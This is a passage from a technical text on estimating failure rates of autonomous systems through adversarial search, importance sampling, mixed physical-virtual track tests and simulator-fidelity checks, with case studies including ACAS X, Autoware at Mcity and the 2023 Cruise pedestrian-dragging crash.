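But the near-collision rates for ACAS X come from much larger simulation studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which Lee and colleagues also quote. Over 5.96 million simulated encounters, a later prototype's rate was 1 in 5,700, compared with 1 in 4,600 for TCAS. The rate for ACAS X was 1 in 2,800 in a second set of 75 million encounters and 1 in 53 in a third set of 100,000. These rates are per encounter, not per flight hour, and the hundredfold difference between sets shows how much the rate depends on the mix of encounters.

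The search gives a probability density for each failure it finds. For the aircraft that crossed during the pilot's delay, the density was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A density is a probability per unit of disturbance, not a probability itself, so expressing a single turn command in radians instead of degrees would multiply it by 57. Lee and colleagues call it an unnormalised measure of likelihood, which helps to rank similar failures but can't be added up into a failure rate.

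They were also reassured that the side-by-side search found 39 near collisions for TCAS and 28 for ACAS X, in line with earlier random sampling. This only weakly supports the ranking, because the counts include up to ten paths from each starting situation and depend on how well the search worked on each system.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) applied adversarial search to two neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Both networks ran in simulations that contained nobody who could be hurt. One drove a racing car on tracks whose shape changed from run to run, and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a human figure that started each run in a different pose, and failed if the figure fell over.

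These failures provided little information to guide a search, because each run was recorded only as a failure or a non-failure. The cross-entropy method needs either a danger score to rank the runs or many failures to learn from. The trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs, and its training had taken only about 300,000 runs.

The researchers solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They took records of runs from the later part of training, which included each run's starting condition, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. They then trained another network, the failure predictor, on these records to estimate the probability of failure from a given start. To search for a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability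 of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

Training the predictor on failures from earlier versions of the agent works well if the chance of failure is roughly the difficulty of the start multiplied by the weakness of the agent. If an early version fails a hundred times as often as the final one, the predictor gets a hundred times as many examples of difficult starts. Its estimate of the final agent's weakness may be far off, but that doesn't matter much because the search uses only the ranking of the starts.

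| Rollouts needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, guided search (median of five agents) | 5 | 33 |
| Rate to within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Rate to within a factor of 3, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

Random testing would take 77 hours on average to find one fall by the humanoid. The guided search took 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including the time to train the predictor. Testing the humanoid at random for 100,000 runs, a third as long as its training, would have a 40% chance of finding no falls.

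In a second experiment, the researchers tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid, taken from different points in training. After 500,000 random runs, an average of 10,000 per version, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so there was no way to choose between them. A longer measurement, with 160,000 runs per version, produced falls in all but two of the 50, so at least 34 of those 36 versions can fall. The guided method chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing chose. Reliability also rose and fell during training, so taking the latest version would have been a poor choice.

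### From search to estimate

The lower half of the table concerns the third task. To estimate a rate, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to build a proposal distribution and weighted the results, as in the highway study. Their setting differs in one respect, because the same start can lead to a fall in one run and not in another. If a start x fails with probability f(x), the proposal with the smallest variance is

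q(x) ∝ π(x)√f(x).

A start that fails 1% of the time should therefore come up a tenth as often, relative to its normal frequency, as one that always fails. When every start either always fails or never fails, √f equals f and the formula gives the ideal proposal described earlier.

The predictor can still miss a kind of failure that the weaker agents never showed, which would cause under-coverage. Uesato and colleagues could check for this because they had measured the true failure rates separately, with 5 million random driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs. Their good results are therefore evidence that the predictor covered the failures of these two agents. A tester who needs the method because random testing would take too many runs can't make the same check. Uesato and colleagues suggest running both methods in parallel and using the random estimate if it includes at least several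 failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't protect against under-coverage when random testing finds no failures.

### What a found failure adds

A failure found by search proves that the system can fail in the simulator, but the search may have exploited the simulator's own errors. Known failures can also help to set a lower bound on the failure rate. If the scenarios are distinct and have known probabilities, the rate is at least the total probability of the scenarios in which the system is known to fail.

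When disturbances are continuous, any exact sequence of them has probability zero, so the tester has to work with a region around the failure. Suppose an adversary finds that the invented drone from earlier fails in fog, and that 1 engagement in 500 is in fog. The tester then runs 100 new engagements, drawn at random from foggy conditions, and the drone harms a civilian in 20 of them. At 95% confidence, the failure rate in fog is at least 13.7%, so the overall rate is at least 0.137/500, or about 1 in 3,700. The search identified fog as a condition to test, but the bound comes from the random sample and the known frequency of fog.

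A lower bound can be enough to reject a system. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, this drone fails it however well it performs in clear weather.

### When the search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, the search ended without a near collision. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell whether a near collision was unreachable or the program failed to find one. The 2,000 runs without a near collision from each of these situations don't justify an upper bound of 3/2,000 on its probability, because the rule of three applies only to random draws from the operating distribution.

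Passing an adversary's tests counts for at least as much as passing random ones only if the adversary searches where the system fails. Suppose the system in the normal example fails only below −3.5, and the adversary assumes that failures occur at high values. The adversary could run a million tests above zero without finding a failure, while about 13,000 random draws would have a 95% chance of producing one.

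Real searches tend to be narrow. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), they usually converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. The ACAS X adversary also controlled only how the pilots flew. The simulated sensors had no noise, and every pilot obeyed the first advisory after exactly five seconds, so the search could not have found a failure caused by a noisy sensor or by a pilot who ignored the advisory.

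Corso and colleagues say that a system may be deemed safe if nobody has found a failure after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, and they describe ways to measure that exploration. One is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the space of disturbances that contains no test. A small radius means that no large region is untested, but the system could still fail between tests. To rule that out, the tester needs to know how much a change in the disturbance can alter the system's behaviour. If a run misses a collision by 100 metres, and a unit change in the disturbance can alter that distance by at most 50 metres, then every disturbance less than two units away is also safe. Testers usually have no such guarantee for a large network, whose output can flip after a tiny change in an image.

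Long scenarios would also need far too many tests. A 50-second encounter between two aircraft, each with a turn, a climb and a speed command every second, has up to 300 numbers to vary. Splitting the range of each into two halves gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Corso and colleagues describe another rule, which is to stop when further tests barely increase the coverage. But a search that got stuck before finishing would also meet this rule.

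A more practical approach is to measure the search by planting known faults in the system and counting how many it finds. Suppose it finds 90% of them, and an assessor thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of a real fault of the same kind. If the search then finds no real fault, that chance falls to 9%. This is useful evidence, but only about faults that are as easy to find as the planted ones, and it doesn't measure how often a remaining fault would cause harm.

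### Repair and fresh evidence

People use these methods to find failures that engineers can study and repair, not to estimate a failure rate. Random testing that finds no failures gives engineers nothing to repair. Lee and colleagues reported their near collisions to the ACAS X developers for this purpose. Before the driving experiment, Uesato and colleagues made crashes about 20 times rarer by training their agents on tracks with sharper bends than usual.

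Researchers can also use a search to decide where to sample. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) proposes a method that carries out all three tasks at once, finding failures as it estimates their distribution. Dietrich and colleagues, whose upper bound appeared in the previous section, first run a search with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of untested situations and the uncertainty of each prediction. The search mostly tests situations near the predicted edge of the failure region, along with some chosen at random so that it doesn't get stuck. They then draw a simple shape around the predicted failures and sample more heavily inside it. If the search misses a failure region, their bound becomes looser but remains valid.

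Other combinations lack this protection. Arief (2025) warns in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* that in practice testers may not know whether they have mapped the failures accurately.

Once engineers have changed a system until it passes the scenarios that an adversary found, passing them shows only that the repairs worked. Uesato and colleagues, for example, tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, which takes little computation and often works better than random testing. One of the humanoid agents handled all of these starting conditions but still fell from others. For the driving agents, fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that could occur in the test, and none caused a crash when replayed. The same agents still crashed on one random track in 200 to 2,700.

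How much a repair lowers the failure rate depends on how common the repaired failures were, not on how many the search found. In the two-region example, an engineer who removed every failure above 4 would reduce the rate only from 26.4 to 23.3 in 100,000. To estimate the remaining rate, the tester needs new random draws, or a new weighted sample, from the repaired system. Rerunning the same adversary is a weaker check because it will tend to miss the failures it missed before.

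### Drones among boxes

Some recent drone tests report failures but not a failure rate. In the UAV Testing Competition, held since 2024, entrants write programs that generate difficult flights for an obstacle-avoidance system. Each program places boxes in a 70-by-40-metre area, and a simulated drone has to fly its mission among them. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), entrants score points for how close the drone comes to a box and for how much their tests differ from one another.

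Rewarding variety is a sensible way to discourage the search from finding the same failure over and over. But the score measures the quality of the test generator and doesn't depend on how often a drone would encounter these layouts in use. Boxes are also a poor substitute for pedestrians, who move and may react to the drone.

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), which counts any distance under 1.5 metres as unsafe, reports that a simulated flight through the same layout can pass in some runs and fail in others, especially in borderline cases. If a layout causes failure in a fifth of runs, a tester who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing a pass and would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

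## A real car among simulated adversarial traffic

The adversarial searches so far attacked simulated vehicles, so any failure they found might have come from errors in how the simulator models the vehicle's motion. Testers can reduce that doubt by driving the real vehicle on an empty track and simulating only the traffic. Feng and colleagues did this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023). They trained the virtual drivers to create dangerous situations and recorded how unusual each manoeuvre was, so they could convert the resulting crashes into a crash rate for ordinary traffic.

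According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the tests took place at Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town in Ann Arbor, and on a highway track at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti.

### Training the virtual drivers

The virtual traffic starts from a model of normal driving. *Development of an Integrated Augmented Reality Testing Environment* (Liu, 2023) describes a highway version built from about 8,200 hours of recorded driving. For each combination of speed, gap and closing speed, the recordings show how often drivers brake, accelerate or change lanes, and each virtual car draws its next action from those frequencies. Small errors build up over a long run, so Liu adjusted the frequencies until the speeds in the simulated traffic matched the recorded ones.

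The researchers then use reinforcement learning to teach a neural network when a nearby car should depart from normal driving. This is difficult because almost every moment on the road is uneventful. If a run contains 1,000 decisions and only five affected whether the cars crashed, ordinary reinforcement learning still adjusts the network for all 1,000, and the other 995 add noise that obscures what the network could learn from those five. They say that this noise grows exponentially as dangerous events become rarer.

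Dense reinforcement learning removes the uninformative moments from the training data and joins the remaining ones together. The remaining moments demand a reaction from the car under test, such as when another driver runs a red light. The network then learns as if the run had consisted only of these moments.

### Turning staged crashes back into a rate

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later platform from the same group, reports a crash that involved two dangerous manoeuvres in a row. A virtual car cut in front of the test car, which braked to a stop and then pulled away very slowly. The car behind then ran into it.

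Suppose, with invented numbers, that a normal driver in the first car would cut in 1 time in 1,000, but the trained network cuts in 1 time in 10. Cutting in then gets a weight of 0.01, the first rate divided by the second. Suppose also that the driver behind fails to brake 1 time in 500 in normal driving and 1 time in 5 in the test, which gives another weight of 0.01. All other decisions follow normal driving and have a weight of 1. The weight of the run is the product of these weights, so this crash counts as 0.0001 of a crash. If 1,000 test miles produce 30 such crashes, the estimate is 0.003 crashes per 1,000 miles, or 3 per million.

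The weights stay manageable because the network rarely intervenes. If it tilted 1,000 choices from 50:50 to 55:45, the weights alone would have a relative variance of about 23,000 per run. Tilting only five choices would give a relative variance of about 0.05. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* identifies this kind of variance as the reason importance sampling often fails in complex traffic and many methods handle only short scenes with few vehicles.

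Under-coverage is still possible. If the car under test sometimes swerves into a nearby vehicle that is driving normally, nothing leads the network to make that failure more frequent, so a short test will probably miss it.

### What is physical on the track

Liu's highway demonstration used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on a 4 km loop. A computer broadcast the positions of the virtual cars to the Lincoln's software, which processed them as if the cars were really there. The simulator received the Lincoln's position, so the virtual cars could react to it.

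Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used the same kind of set-up at Mcity. They also tested Autoware entirely in simulation and tested a Tesla Model 3 against dummies on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over.

| | Autoware in simulation | Lincoln with Autoware among virtual traffic | Tesla among dummies |
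|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, brakes and steering | Modelled | Physical | Physical |
| Other road users | Modelled | Modelled | Physical dummies on programmed paths |
| Detecting them | Skipped: the software receives their true positions | Skipped in the same way | The Tesla's own sensors |
| Result | 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles | Several laps with various crashes | 10 cases passed out of 10 |

He and colleagues point out that a simulated failure rate depends on two estimates, one of how the system behaves and one of how its surroundings behave, and that errors in either can make the risk look lower than it is. Putting a real car on the track replaces part of the first estimate with the car's actual behaviour. If the Lincoln needs more distance to stop than the simulator assumes, the track test includes that extra distance. The test car still differs from a deployed one, because a separate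 controller followed the path Autoware planned. The second estimate, the behaviour of other road users, is still entirely modelled.

### One crash every 332 miles

Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, through junctions, roundabouts and an urban main road. Autoware's estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles in Michigan's crash records. The crashes included head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions. The track tests produced similar types of crashes, but the estimated rate comes only from the simulation.

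Sun and colleagues had earlier estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware, from about 6,000 laps, and called it about 2,000 times the human rate. Much of the difference between "1,000 times" and "2,000 times" comes from the human benchmark, which was lower in the earlier paper, at 1.86 crashes per million miles. That is close to the national figure of one police-reportable crash per 530,000 miles in the University of Michigan's *Combining real, virtual worlds improves driverless vehicle testing*. None of these are injury rates, and Liu and colleagues include impacts with a speed difference below 5 miles an hour, which human drivers often don't report.

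Sun and colleagues put the acceleration from this kind of testing at 1,000 to 100,000 times. Michigan Engineering's article gives a factor of 1,000 in its headline, but its first sentence gives a 99.99% cut in test miles, which is a factor of 10,000. The exact factor matters a great deal on a physical track. For a car that crashes as often as Michigan's human drivers, plain sampling would need about 33 million miles to estimate the crash rate to within 10%. A thousandfold acceleration reduces that to 33,000 miles, or about 13,400 laps of the 4 km loop, and a factor of 100,000 reduces it to about 134 laps.

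Autoware crashed so often that accelerated testing was hardly necessary to estimate its crash rate. At the estimated rate, 33,000 miles in ordinary simulated traffic would produce about a hundred crashes. Driving that distance at 20 miles an hour takes about 1,700 hours, which several computers could simulate in a few weeks even at real-time speed. This would be an easy way to check the weighted estimate, but agreement for such a poor driver wouldn't show that the weights also work for one that rarely crashes.

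The tests were more clearly useful for finding faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after planning a new path around a virtual car that had strayed slightly into its way. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions, and the developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction to give way to a car facing a red light, because its predictions of other cars' movements ignored traffic lights.

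### What the Michigan crash records can confirm

According to Tsinghua University, Feng expects manufacturers, governments and insurers to rely on this kind of research when they decide whether automated cars are ready for large-scale use. For that purpose, the estimated rate has to be accurate for real roads.

Liu and colleagues checked their virtual traffic against Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the mix of crash types was similar to that in Ann Arbor. But Sun and colleagues explain that they can tune the probability of each dangerous manoeuvre until the simulated crash rate matches the recorded one. A match achieved by tuning doesn't show that the model can predict crashes it wasn't fitted to.

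Matching the human crash rate also does not determine how often an automated car would crash. Suppose that virtual drivers make 30 dangerous manoeuvres per million miles near other cars, and that the other human driver fails to avoid a crash in 10% of cases. That gives 3 crashes per million miles. The rate would be the same with 3,000 dangerous manoeuvres that each had a 0.1% chance of causing a crash. If an automated car in the same traffic failed to avoid a crash in half of these manoeuvres, it would crash 15 times per million miles in the first version and 1,500 times in the second, although both versions reproduce the human crash rate.

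Near misses could help tell the two versions apart, because the second has a hundred times as many dangerous manoeuvres. Michigan Engineering describes sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record each road user's speed and direction, and these might provide suitable near-miss counts. Liu and colleagues had no real-world data to compare directly with the traffic density, speed and waiting times in the Mcity simulation.

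Liu's earlier report shows how much the choice of traffic model can affect the estimated crash rate. He ran the same simulated automated car in two versions of highway traffic, in 400-metre runs. The car never crashed in traffic from SUMO, a widely used simulator, but it crashed 276 times in traffic based on the recordings, or 5.5 times per 100,000 runs. SUMO's drivers follow rules designed to avoid accidents, so the lack of crashes there was little evidence that the car was safe. The newer model was more realistic but still gave every driver the same habits and every vehicle the same class, with no lorries and no especially aggressive drivers.

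A better check would be to run the test on a car whose crash rate on public roads is known. Waymo's record is long enough for this, at least for the more common kinds of crash.

### Harm that this trial cannot produce

In the Autoware tests, the car's software received everyone's true position, so it could not overlook a pedestrian. Sun and colleagues have added pedestrians and cyclists to the virtual traffic, including a pedestrian who runs across the road against a red light. This tests whether the car brakes in time once its software has the person's position, but not whether its cameras and lidar would have detected them.

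In a separate set of simulated tests, Liu and colleagues gave Autoware perfect information, and it still hit the pedestrian in 26 of 33 cases where the pedestrian crossed away from a marked crossing. It hit nobody in 50 cases at marked crossings, each run three times, but in six of those 150 runs it drove into the pedestrian's path less than a second after they had left it. The researchers deliberately picked more of the difficult cases, so 26 out of 33 is not a failure rate for ordinary streets.

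The Tesla had to detect obstacles itself. It stopped for a child-sized dummy in all five cases, at a normal driving speed of about 20 miles an hour. If the five cases were random draws from some mix of crossings, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate for that mix would be 45%. The study's test of pedestrian perception therefore included far too few cases to estimate how often the car would miss a pedestrian.

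The tests also left out bad weather. The highway recordings came from dry roads in daylight, and the Mcity tests assumed daytime with sun or cloud. NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* says that the 2023 study focused on moving objects and road geometry, and that researchers could add weather later. Liu's system can already overlay rain, snow or fog on the camera image, but the overlay doesn't make the track slippery or scatter a real lidar's beams.

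The simulated laps also end at the first crash, so they leave out cases where a car hits somebody, drives on and injures them again.

Other groups also combine physical and virtual testing, as in *MetAdv* (2025), a platform for adversarial tests of automated driving. Feng suggested that his training method could also be used to test medical robots and aerospace systems. A similar trial of the armed drone from the earlier examples would fly a real aircraft over an empty range and send its software the positions of virtual civilians. It could reveal whether wind or slow controls bring the drone or its weapon too close to them. But if the software also receives labels identifying the civilians, the trial won't test for the classifier's most dangerous mistake, failing to recognize a civilian. Testers could instead add the virtual civilians to the drone's camera images, but the result would then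 depend on whether the classifier treats simulated people as it treats real ones.

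## Simulator fidelity: a missed pedestrian collision and paired physical trials

In October 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise, the taxi's operator, had recorded no pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. A simulator could have predicted this crash only if it had included the preceding events at roughly the right frequency and modelled the car's response correctly. Physical trials can correct a simulator's average error, and two studies from 2025 measured how much combining trials with simulation reduces the number of trials needed. The reduction is almost zero when the harm is too rare to appear in the physical trials.

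### The San Francisco collision

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both pulled away, and a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. While she walked through the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated towards her from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because a learned model predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane.

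Cruise's software had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles an hour. About two seconds later she came into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped.

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its cars pulled out of traffic after some collisions and stayed put after others, depending partly on where the impact was. The woman was so close to the bumper that the car's body largely hid her from its lidar, and the software classified a frontal impact as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped only because a wheel spinning against her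 legs triggered a fault mode, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software was also wrong about the car's position. The woman survived with serious injuries.

### What Cruise had tested

Neither investigation established what Cruise had simulated before the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators and left the safety of the cars to engineers, according to its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes, but Koopman notes that it also excluded safety engineering.

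Cruise had not fixed the fault before the crash, whatever testing it had done. The recall covered all 950 copies of its driverless software, in releases going back to October 2021. After the crash, Cruise searched its driving records and extensively simulated similar situations, which took about three weeks because the circumstances were so rare. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. So Cruise was able to simulate something close to this event once it knew what to look for.

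Cruise's managers did not think they should have foreseen the accident. The programmer Dan Luu, in his notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, quotes a company lawyer who agreed that the California regulator's questions were an "insane hypothetical". The chief executive suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, and the chief operating officer suspected that it would have stopped in time. That may have been true, but the simulation would have tested whether the car brakes for a pedestrian in plain view and could not have revealed the fault in its response to a collision. Koopman advises that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

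The repair was also narrow, changing only the collision detection subsystem. Cruise said the update would have kept the car still on October 2, but NHTSA, the federal regulator, was investigating the broader question of whether the cars took enough care around pedestrians. It had two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

In an earlier and much more ordinary case, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. People do that every day, so a short list of common street scenes should have included it, though few people would have listed a pedestrian thrown under one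 car by another. The Tempe car had a safety driver, who was not watching the road. Cruise had removed its safety drivers, and Koopman argues that one could have prevented the dragging.

### Three errors in a simulated rate

A failure rate depends on how often each scenario x occurs in use, π(x), and on the probability f(x) that the system causes harm in it. A simulator has its own values for these, πₛ(x) and fₛ(x). A scenario is missing from the simulator if πₛ(x) is zero but π(x) is not. It has the wrong frequency if πₛ(x) is positive but differs from π(x), and the wrong outcome if fₛ(x) differs from f(x).

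Suppose, with invented numbers, that another vehicle knocks a person into a taxi's path ten times in 100 million miles, and that the taxi drags the person in half of those cases.

| | Person lands in the path, per 100 million miles | Share dragged | Draggings per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Simulator lacks the event | 0 | – | 0 |
| Simulator has the wrong frequency | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
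| Simulator has the wrong outcome | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

Neither more rollouts nor importance sampling, which takes πₛ and fₛ as given, would fix any of these errors. The last two rows give the same rate, so the tester can't tell from the total whether the frequency or the outcome is wrong. Crash records and traffic recordings can correct a frequency, but correcting an outcome takes physical trials or a better model of the car.

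A small modelling error can change the outcome a simulator records. A car travelling at 18.4 miles an hour needs about 16 feet to stop when braking at 0.7 g, which is hard braking on a dry road. To stop before reaching the woman, the Cruise car had to start braking within about a fifth of a second of her entering its lane. It sent the braking command after about half a second. A simulator that assumed a delay of a tenth of a second would have recorded a near miss. One that ended each run at first contact, as the simulated Mcity laps did, would have recorded the collision but not the dragging.

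The frequency of such an event is hard to estimate even after one has happened. One event in 5 million miles gives an exact 95% interval from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million, and an estimate made only because a crash has just occurred will tend to be too high. Cruise's own range is narrower but still spans a factor of ten. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, Cruise's range implies a serious collision once every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

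A missing event is the hardest to correct, because nobody knows to look for it. A cautious general rule can help. Koopman suggests that after a collision a car should wait briefly for a remote operator before moving, which would also cover collisions no engineer had imagined. In San Francisco an operator connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over. However, waiting cars block traffic, and Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for that.

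### How close the simulator must be

Total variation distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any single event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Let P describe complete runs in the world, including how they end, and let Q describe complete runs in the simulator. The distance then includes all three errors. Harm is one of the possible events, so

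real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + TV(P, Q).

If the simulated rate is 1 in a million and the distance is at most 0.001, the real rate is at most 0.000001 + 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000. The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because a simulator could be exactly right about 999 real runs in 1,000 and omit the situation in the remaining one, where the system could cause harm every time.

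Confirming a distance of 0.001 also takes many physical tests. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 real runs to rule out an event that happens in 1 of 1,000 real runs and never in the simulator. But 3,000 real runs without harm already bound the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000, without a simulator.

A much better bound follows from the stronger assumption that no run is more than C times as likely in the world as in the simulator. The real failure rate is then at most C times the simulated rate. If C is 10 and the simulated rate is 1 in a million, the real rate is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound shrinks in proportion to the simulated rate, whereas a limit on total variation allows the whole error to fall on the rare failures. If the simulator gives zero probability to an event that can happen in the world, no finite C is large enough.

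This assumption is hard to verify. To confirm by sampling that the real rate is at most ten times the simulated one, the tester needs 300,000 harmless demands in the world, which would establish the limit of 1 in 100,000 directly. The tester can instead argue for the ratio piece by piece. If each scenario is at most a times as frequent in the world as in the simulator, and at most b times as likely to end in harm, then the real failure rate is at most a × b times the simulated one.

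Police forces, insurers and road agencies could help check *a* for taxis, because how often drivers knock pedestrians into the next lane hardly depends on Cruise's software, and human drivers cover far more miles than any test fleet. The value of *b* depends on the particular software and car. If each scenario always ends the same way, a finite *b* requires that the simulator never produces a safe run where the real car would hurt somebody. The manufacturer can check this for scenarios it can stage, and a regulator can review the evidence, but neither can check it for scenarios nobody has thought of.

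### The probability of failure per scenario

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a simulator with the road using the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), a failure rate that counts each scenario as one demand. Like the drone's failure rate over empty streets and crowds, pfs is an average over classes of scenario, weighted by how often each class occurs.

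This explains why testing by class can work so well and still miss a collision like the one in San Francisco. Suppose one class makes up 1 in 10,000 of the scenarios a car encounters in use, and the car fails in 5% of the scenarios in that class. A test of 10,000 random scenarios will include about one from the class, so the chance of seeing a failure of this kind is about 5%. If testers instead divide the 10,000 tests equally among 100 classes, the chance rises to 99.4% if this class is one of the 100, because it gets 100 tests, but falls to zero if it isn't.

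For fidelity, Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the estimated pfs in simulation and on the road into three parts:

- the sampling error of the simulated estimate, which shrinks with more rollouts;
- the simulator's bias, meaning the true simulated pfs minus the true real pfs;
- the sampling error of the road estimate, which shrinks with more road tests.

Only a better simulator reduces the bias. They accept a simulator if, with a chosen confidence, the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Their worked example requires 95% confidence and sets the tolerance at 2 percentage points. It counts near misses as failures, and 500 road scenarios produce 17, a rate of 3.4%.

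| Simulator | Rollouts | Near misses | Simulated rate | Confidence that the estimates agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Original, more rollouts | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved | 2,000 | 58 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes, and 50,000 rollouts in the example then give a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval covers only the rate in the simulator. Adding the tolerance of 2 percentage points on each side widens it to between 0.7% and 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone give 1.8% to 5.0%, so the simulation has not lowered the upper limit.

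The check is far too easy to pass when failures are rare. If neither the road scenarios nor the rollouts contain a failure, both estimates are zero and agree, however bad the simulator is. Zhao and colleagues warn that when pfs is very small, a small road sample will generally contain no failures, and the test may certify a simulator with a similar inaccuracy. To show that a simulator is faithful, they would combine the statistics with evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development in a Bayesian argument, which they leave to future work. They would also like a test that treats the two directions of error differently, because a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, while a missed hazard can be catastrophic.

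### Correcting the average with paired trials

If the tester reruns each physical trial in simulation under the same conditions, the pairs show how well the simulator predicts individual results, which a comparison of the two overall rates cannot show. The method of control variates uses this information to improve the estimate from the physical trials.

Suppose a car passes a dummy on a test track 100 times, with an average gap of 3.0 metres. Simulations of the same 100 passes give an average of 3.4 metres, while 10,000 further simulated passes, drawn from the same distribution, give 3.9 metres. The 100 passes on the track were evidently harder than usual, so the average of 3.0 is probably too low. The corrected estimate is

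3.0 + β × (3.9 − 3.4),

where β describes how strongly the real gap follows the simulated one. With β = 0.8, the estimate is 3.4 metres. The simulator can be too optimistic in every run without spoiling the result, because the method uses only differences between simulated averages.

With the best choice of β, n physical trials and k extra simulations, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(F)/n) × (1 − r² × k/(n + k)),

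where F is the physical result and r is the correlation between the paired results. When k is much larger than n, the share of the variance that remains is 1 − r². A correlation of 0.9 leaves 0.19, so 190 paired trials are as good as 1,000 unpaired ones, a saving of about four fifths. A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to cars and a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used a related method on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other small objects. That method adds the average difference between real and simulated scores to the simulated average, which amounts to fixing β near 1.

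| Test | Paired physical trials | Correlation | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's closest distance to another vehicle at junctions (Luo and colleagues) | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot's speed error (Luo and colleagues) | 200 | 0.07 | none |
| Robot arm with a single-task network (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Robot arm with a general-purpose network, four starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
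| The same network, three starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | −0.05 | none |

The car result is the strongest. Without the simulator, Luo and colleagues would have needed 807 real episodes to match the precision of 138 paired ones. According to the formula, with the 781 extra simulations they had, even a perfect correlation would have reduced the number of real episodes needed by only 85%.

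For the four-legged robot, the researchers tried to make a useless simulator useful by training a small network to predict the real speed error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. Trained on 50 of the 200 pairs, the network raised the correlation to 0.62. The paper claims that matching the improvement without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. But the variance fell by only 6%, equivalent to running about 6% more tests. The 38% figure seems to leave out the pairs the researchers used to train the network.

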